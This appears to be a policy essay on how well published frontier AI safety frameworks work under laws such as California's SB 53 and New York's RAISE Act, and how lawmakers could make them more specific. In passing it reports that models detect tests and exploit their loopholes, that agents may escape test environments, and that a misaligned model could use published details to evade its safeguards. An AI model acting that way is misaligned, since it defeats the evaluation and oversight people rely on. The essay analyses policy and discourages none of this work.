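*Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) lists six conditions under which disclosure is likely to succeed. Safety frameworks meet some of them, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and can reduce the risks if they want to.

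Fung and colleagues doubt that disclosure will work if people disagree about how to measure improvement. They give schools as an example, since parents and teachers do not agree on what test scores show. Researchers have the same disagreement about AI. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and note that there is no rigorous science of evaluation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A letter grade for AI safety would therefore be hard to justify.

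Disclosure is suitable only where uneven results are acceptable, and this is the condition that frameworks most clearly fail. Some companies respond to disclosure and others do not. That may be tolerable for restaurants, since a diner can avoid one with a C grade. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring petrol stations to label it, because labels would have left some children breathing more lead than others. Similarly, if four AI developers secure their models and a fifth lets a criminal use one to make a pathogen, choosing one of the four safer companies does not protect its customers.

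This also weakens the market pressure that the action cycle depends on. A diner who picks a clean restaurant avoids getting sick, but a customer who picks the developer with the best biological safeguards gets almost no personal protection, because an attacker could use another developer's model. Even a customer who had read every framework would have little selfish reason to pay more for the safest product.

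These objections are serious if publication alone is supposed to make developers safe. California's lawmakers also had a more modest purpose. Bommasani and colleagues expected transparency to inform "future policymakers" as well as consumers, and argued that governments should adopt policies that generate evidence while the science is immature. A framework could serve that purpose without influencing any customers, as long as legislators could learn from it what developers do now and where they differ.

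Shen and colleagues supply a useful test for this. They describe three gaps in laws that make developers disclose their training data, such as California's AB 2013, and each has a counterpart in the laws on frameworks:

- **Specification:** the law does not ask for the facts that its goal requires. A musician who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her songs learns nothing from a summary that mentions "copyrighted works". In the same way, a legislator who wants to know when a developer would stop a release learns little from a description of how the company "approaches" thresholds.
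- **Enforcement:** nobody has the staff or the skill to check the answers. AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency. SB 53 does, but it does not provide for routine checks either.
- **Impact:** accurate information changes nothing because readers have no good alternative. If every developer trains on most of the internet, a customer cannot avoid the practice by switching. If every leading framework is vague, a customer cannot switch to a specific one.

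The first gap matters most for frameworks. The Attorney General can only hold a company to what it wrote, so better enforcement cannot make a vague document informative.

Bommasani and colleagues argued for independent verification alongside publication, citing the history of consumer products and the energy industry. SB 53 provides less verification than they recommended, since each developer decides whether outsiders test its models.

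### Who reads a framework, and what can they do with it?

Ordinary customers probably do not read frameworks, and the evidence on mortgage disclosures and privacy policies gives no reason to expect them to start. Shen and colleagues recommend designing AI disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else.

Ben-Shahar is sceptical of this defence, arguing that reliable intermediaries mostly substitute for mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. A restaurant critic, for example, can eat the food. But an outsider cannot discover a developer's release procedure by using its chatbot. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out its risk tiers in September 2026 only because OpenAI had published a framework that contained them.

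**Watchdog groups and journalists** can quickly compare what a company promised with what it did. They are weaker at the last step of the action cycle, in which the company responds, because they can embarrass a company but cannot make it assign a tier. OpenAI, for example, kept the same kind of ratings after the September accusation. Weil and colleagues also warn that third parties may have different agendas from the people they claim to represent, which is a reason to check a watchdog's reading against the text.

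Researchers can compare companies and track changes over years. SaferAI's scores are the best example so far. Developers can learn from this work what their competitors do better, and legislators can learn which practices are common enough to require. The work depends on text that different readers would interpret the same way.

**Regulators** have the most power and may be the most important readers. A framework gives the California Attorney General a list of duties that a company has accepted, so it can matter even if it never informs anyone's choice. The reply in The Regulatory Review defends a similar part of securities law, which lets investors and the government sue over false accounts. Neither main theory covers this use in much depth, because both concentrate on how information changes decisions. A regulator still needs staff who can tell whether a test was any good, and Shen and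 colleagues find that government agencies have few or no AI experts.

Investors influenced mine safety, apparently because the safety records appeared in a document they already used. SB 53 puts frameworks on developers' own websites, where investors have to look for them. Investors might care about a framework that showed a company risked a large lawsuit or a forced recall, but it would have to be specific enough to show that one company's risk was higher than another's.

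Insurers could in principle read frameworks closely, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer asked to cover damage by a developer's AI agents would want to know how often agents had escaped their test environments and how quickly the company had noticed. It might learn from the framework only that the company monitors its agents. The insurer could ask for the figures privately and refuse to sell a policy without them, so Ben-Shahar's argument about intermediaries is right here. It could also make compliance with the framework a condition of cover, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep its commitments but also another reason to make few of them.

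**Employees** are the only readers who can see whether the framework is true. Managers may also learn from writing it. A company that has to explain who can stop a release might discover that nobody can, and fix the problem before anyone outside notices, much as some chemical companies cut their emissions before the public reacted. This is less likely if lawyers write the framework by summarising existing policies.

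Once the framework is public, the company's safety staff can compare it with their daily work. They have something definite to report if the company skips a test it named in the framework, but if it promised only "appropriate" testing, they have to argue with their managers about what was appropriate.

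## How could the law make published frameworks more specific?

Lawmakers could specify what frameworks must contain, or give someone outside the company the power to reject a vague one. New York already has an office that can write rules on how detailed frameworks must be, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and federal and California proposals go further. Developers currently have a legal reason to promise less, because a state can penalise them for breaking a promise but rarely for making a weak one.

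### Why a developer gains by promising less

Suppose a company releases ten models a year and wants two outside laboratories to test each one before release. It expects one round of tests in twenty to fall through, perhaps because a laboratory is too busy. If its framework promises these tests, the company will break that promise about once every two years, and each breach could cost up to $1 million in California. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the company can run the same tests and will probably owe nothing when a round falls through.

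The expected fine is at most $500,000 a year, which is trivial for a company this size. Its lawyers probably worry more about an investigation that exposes internal documents. But higher fines would worsen the problem unless the law also set a minimum for what a framework must contain. If each day counted as a separate violation and each untested model stayed on sale for 90 days, the expected fine for the same promise could be $45 million a year.

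California's legislators knew they were leaving this choice to developers. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for developers' plans.

The EU Code probably creates the strongest pressure toward more specific frameworks, since a signatory that promises less than its competitors will struggle to call its framework state-of-the-art. But the AI Office reads the full text and the public may get only a summary, so this pressure could improve the full text without making the published version less vague.

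Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies also care about their reputation and want to look "best in class", particularly when a competitor has publicly shown better practice. But a company can get much of the same benefit from a voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not oblige it to follow. Safety staff may push for firm commitments because these help them in arguments with managers. Customers probably push least, since few read frameworks.

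The evidence for this argument is mixed. Two examples fit it. OpenAI's statutory framework does not assign safeguards to its tiers, although its voluntary policy does, and xAI dropped two numerical limits from the risk chapters of its second statutory framework. ARI, a campaign group, also complains that developers have "backslid on safety" over the past year.

But xAI had already dropped a promise of outside testing before SB 53 passed, so the law cannot explain all of the weakening. Five developers also published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The effect of the penalties is hard to isolate because there are so few companies, all under heavy competitive pressure. I think the laws have made frameworks longer but not much more definite.

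### Rules from a regulator

Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the Act. The office could use this power to define "in detail", for example by requiring a company to name the tests it uses, the result that triggers a safeguard and the job title of the person who decides. A company that wrote only that "senior experts review the results" would then be breaking the law.

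The office probably could not tell a company where to set its threshold, because the Act only requires the company to describe how it sets one.

Under Section 1429, the office also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. A developer could argue that permission to consider a requirement is not permission to impose it. That reading seems weak because the office does not need a statute's permission to consider a requirement.

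Governor Hochul's signing memo would help the office defend a rule on how detailed frameworks must be. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the first bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The firm also quotes her as saying that the amendments would make developers publish frameworks "with standardized criteria". The final Act lists topics but gives no criteria for how fully a company must cover them, so a rule could supply the criteria she described.

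*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. EconoTimes calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The office does not appear to have proposed a rule on frameworks, so companies may have to guess what "in detail" means when the Act takes effect on 1 January.

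The main objection is that a small office would be writing rules for companies that understand the technology far better than it does. Funding should be less of a problem, because the Act makes large developers pay the cost of administering it.

SB 53 gives no California agency the power to decide how detailed published frameworks must be, so the state could issue guidance but would need new legislation for a binding rule.

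The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, treats the level of detail as an early choice that will shape California's approach for years. Its summary says companies should disclose the evidence behind their safety practices to help lawmakers decide what to do next, but it doesn't specify how much detail is enough. A threshold that depends only on "expert judgement" gives too little detail to help lawmakers in this way, because they can't learn from it what the experts look for. The report also advises California to improve its ability to evaluate models and assess companies' claims.

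Several contributors to the advice disclose that they have changed jobs since finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead California's 2025 expert study, is now at Anthropic, which must publish a framework under SB 53. Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports and helps carry out the law. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the advice, but two of its writers now work for organizations with duties under the law.

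### Standard questions

A regulator could also ask every developer the same questions, so that readers could compare their answers directly. Charnock and colleagues have drafted 15 questions about the models that companies use internally. These include whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.

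The same method would suit frameworks. A form could require companies to state which test result would stop a release, which safeguards must be in place first, and who can overrule the safety team. A company could lawfully answer "none" or "nobody", but it would have to do so publicly. This would partly solve the incentive problem, because it would be easier to see when a company had promised less.

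Standard questions can also mislead, as happened when factories reported toxic chemicals by weight. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and programming skills. They concede that such tests are hard to run reliably, and that the best models may be close to the maximum on both, which would make the scores less informative. A form that asked companies to name and explain their own tests would stay useful for longer, but the answers would be somewhat harder to compare.

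### A full copy for the regulator

Some details are too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give the public a summary and send the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

David Rein of METR, an outsider given access, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A public document detailed enough to allow that work would also have helped thieves.

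The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require any developer that redacts a published document to send the full text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. New York's office might also receive full texts under section 1429, although the section does not specify that the frameworks the office receives would be unredacted.

A regulator with the full text could check whether each redaction was necessary. But access to the full text would do little about vagueness unless the law also required particular contents, because the company may never have written the missing details down.

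Giving an official the complete document might also leave the public with less, because a company can then publish a thin summary and argue that someone responsible has seen the rest. A collection of every developer's security details would also attract hackers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Other states then wouldn't have to build their own system, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

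### Outside auditors

The Illinois audits and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits concentrate on whether a company did what it promised, rather than on whether the promise was adequate.

| Scheme | What the outsider judges | Who needs it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Whether the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks | Large frontier developers | From 2028 |
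| FRONTIER Act audit | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Large developers, as the bill defines them | Within a year of enactment for existing developers |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The very largest developers | Within a year of the first suitable licence for existing developers |
| California verification | Whether a model is safe | Nobody has to use it | Criteria due May 2027 |

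Illinois auditors could make frameworks more specific. An auditor cannot easily confirm that a company's testing was "appropriate", so it may ask what the company means by the word and press for clearer text. But the auditor could also conclude that the company complied because the company promised so little in its framework. The Illinois Act is unclear about which the auditor should do.

The federal bill's verifiers would have a harder job. At least every six months, these licensed organisations would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, and nobody can reliably estimate either.

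A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and readers might then struggle to find the serious ones.

Auditors may also lack independence. The bill bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer would still choose the auditor, which might be lenient to keep the client. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about AI evaluation and its pitfalls.

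The bill is also unclear about how much of the audit report officials would see. It gives them a redacted copy, but its general rule on redactions seems to require a full one.

California passed two laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and that AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may consider an SB 813 audit without treating it as conclusive.

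A California State Assembly analysis describes two levels of standards in the auditing legislation as it then stood. Minimum standards would test compliance with state law, and advanced standards would test whether a model went substantially further. If the state writes advanced standards, it could use them as an official example of good practice to compare frameworks with.

### A legal minimum

The most direct remedy is to specify in law what a framework must contain. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and would review them every year. Developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, so they would have about six months to adapt. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, which would give developers a strong reason to promise very little if there were no minimum requirements.

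The bill would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It would therefore cover many developers below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but not a laboratory with billions in investment and almost no sales.

The U.S. House of Representatives text is weaker than SB 53 in some places. Its list of topics has no separate item on applying safeguards or on the risks of internal use, though it mentions both in the item on release decisions. It bans misleading statements only in transparency reports, and only when the developer knows they are wrong. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse in January unless it does.

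California may move sooner. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started a review of the state's AI safety rules. The advisers' task included placing independent experts inside AI companies to verify their frameworks, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and that it require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

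On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing for laws that have not yet passed. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra calls the recommendations "a starting point" and wants standards and independent verification written into law. Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, while an ordinary bill usually takes effect the following January.

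Some of these proposals would regulate what companies do as well as what they publish. A law could require each company to state which test result would stop a release, or it could forbid the release of any model with a particular result. A ban would make vague frameworks matter less, because the state could enforce its own standard. It would also probably face fewer First Amendment objections than a requirement to publish more.

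A law that set binding limits on risk would be much harder to write, because legislators would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU Code, each company instead proposes and justifies its own level. Moses supports binding rules but notes that there is no consensus on how they should work, and expects the federal government to resist them.

### The case against more detail

Published details can help thieves, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use them to evade the safeguards meant to control it. Redaction removes the obviously risky details, but attackers can combine seemingly harmless details from several documents.

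Publishing details about internal use could also speed up the race between companies. If a developer disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. This seems a good reason to withhold exact numbers from the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only broad figures in such cases and giving the rest to regulators confidentially.

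Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly, as AEI warns. This is a strong objection to a rule that names one test for every company, but a weaker one to a rule that makes each company name the tests it currently uses, because the company can change its list without waiting for the regulator.

The most serious objection to making every safety document binding is that developers may stop writing useful ones. Anthropic has published a list of its security controls, though no law required it to. Under a binding rule, a cautious company might fill in the official form and publish nothing else.

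Lawmakers could reduce that risk by making specific promises legally safer to publish. SB 53's good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework. If California extended it to failures that a company had made reasonable efforts to prevent and had promptly disclosed, the company in the first example could promise two outside tests without fearing a fine if a laboratory cancelled. This would make the law harder to enforce, since almost every company accused of a breach would claim to have tried to prevent it.
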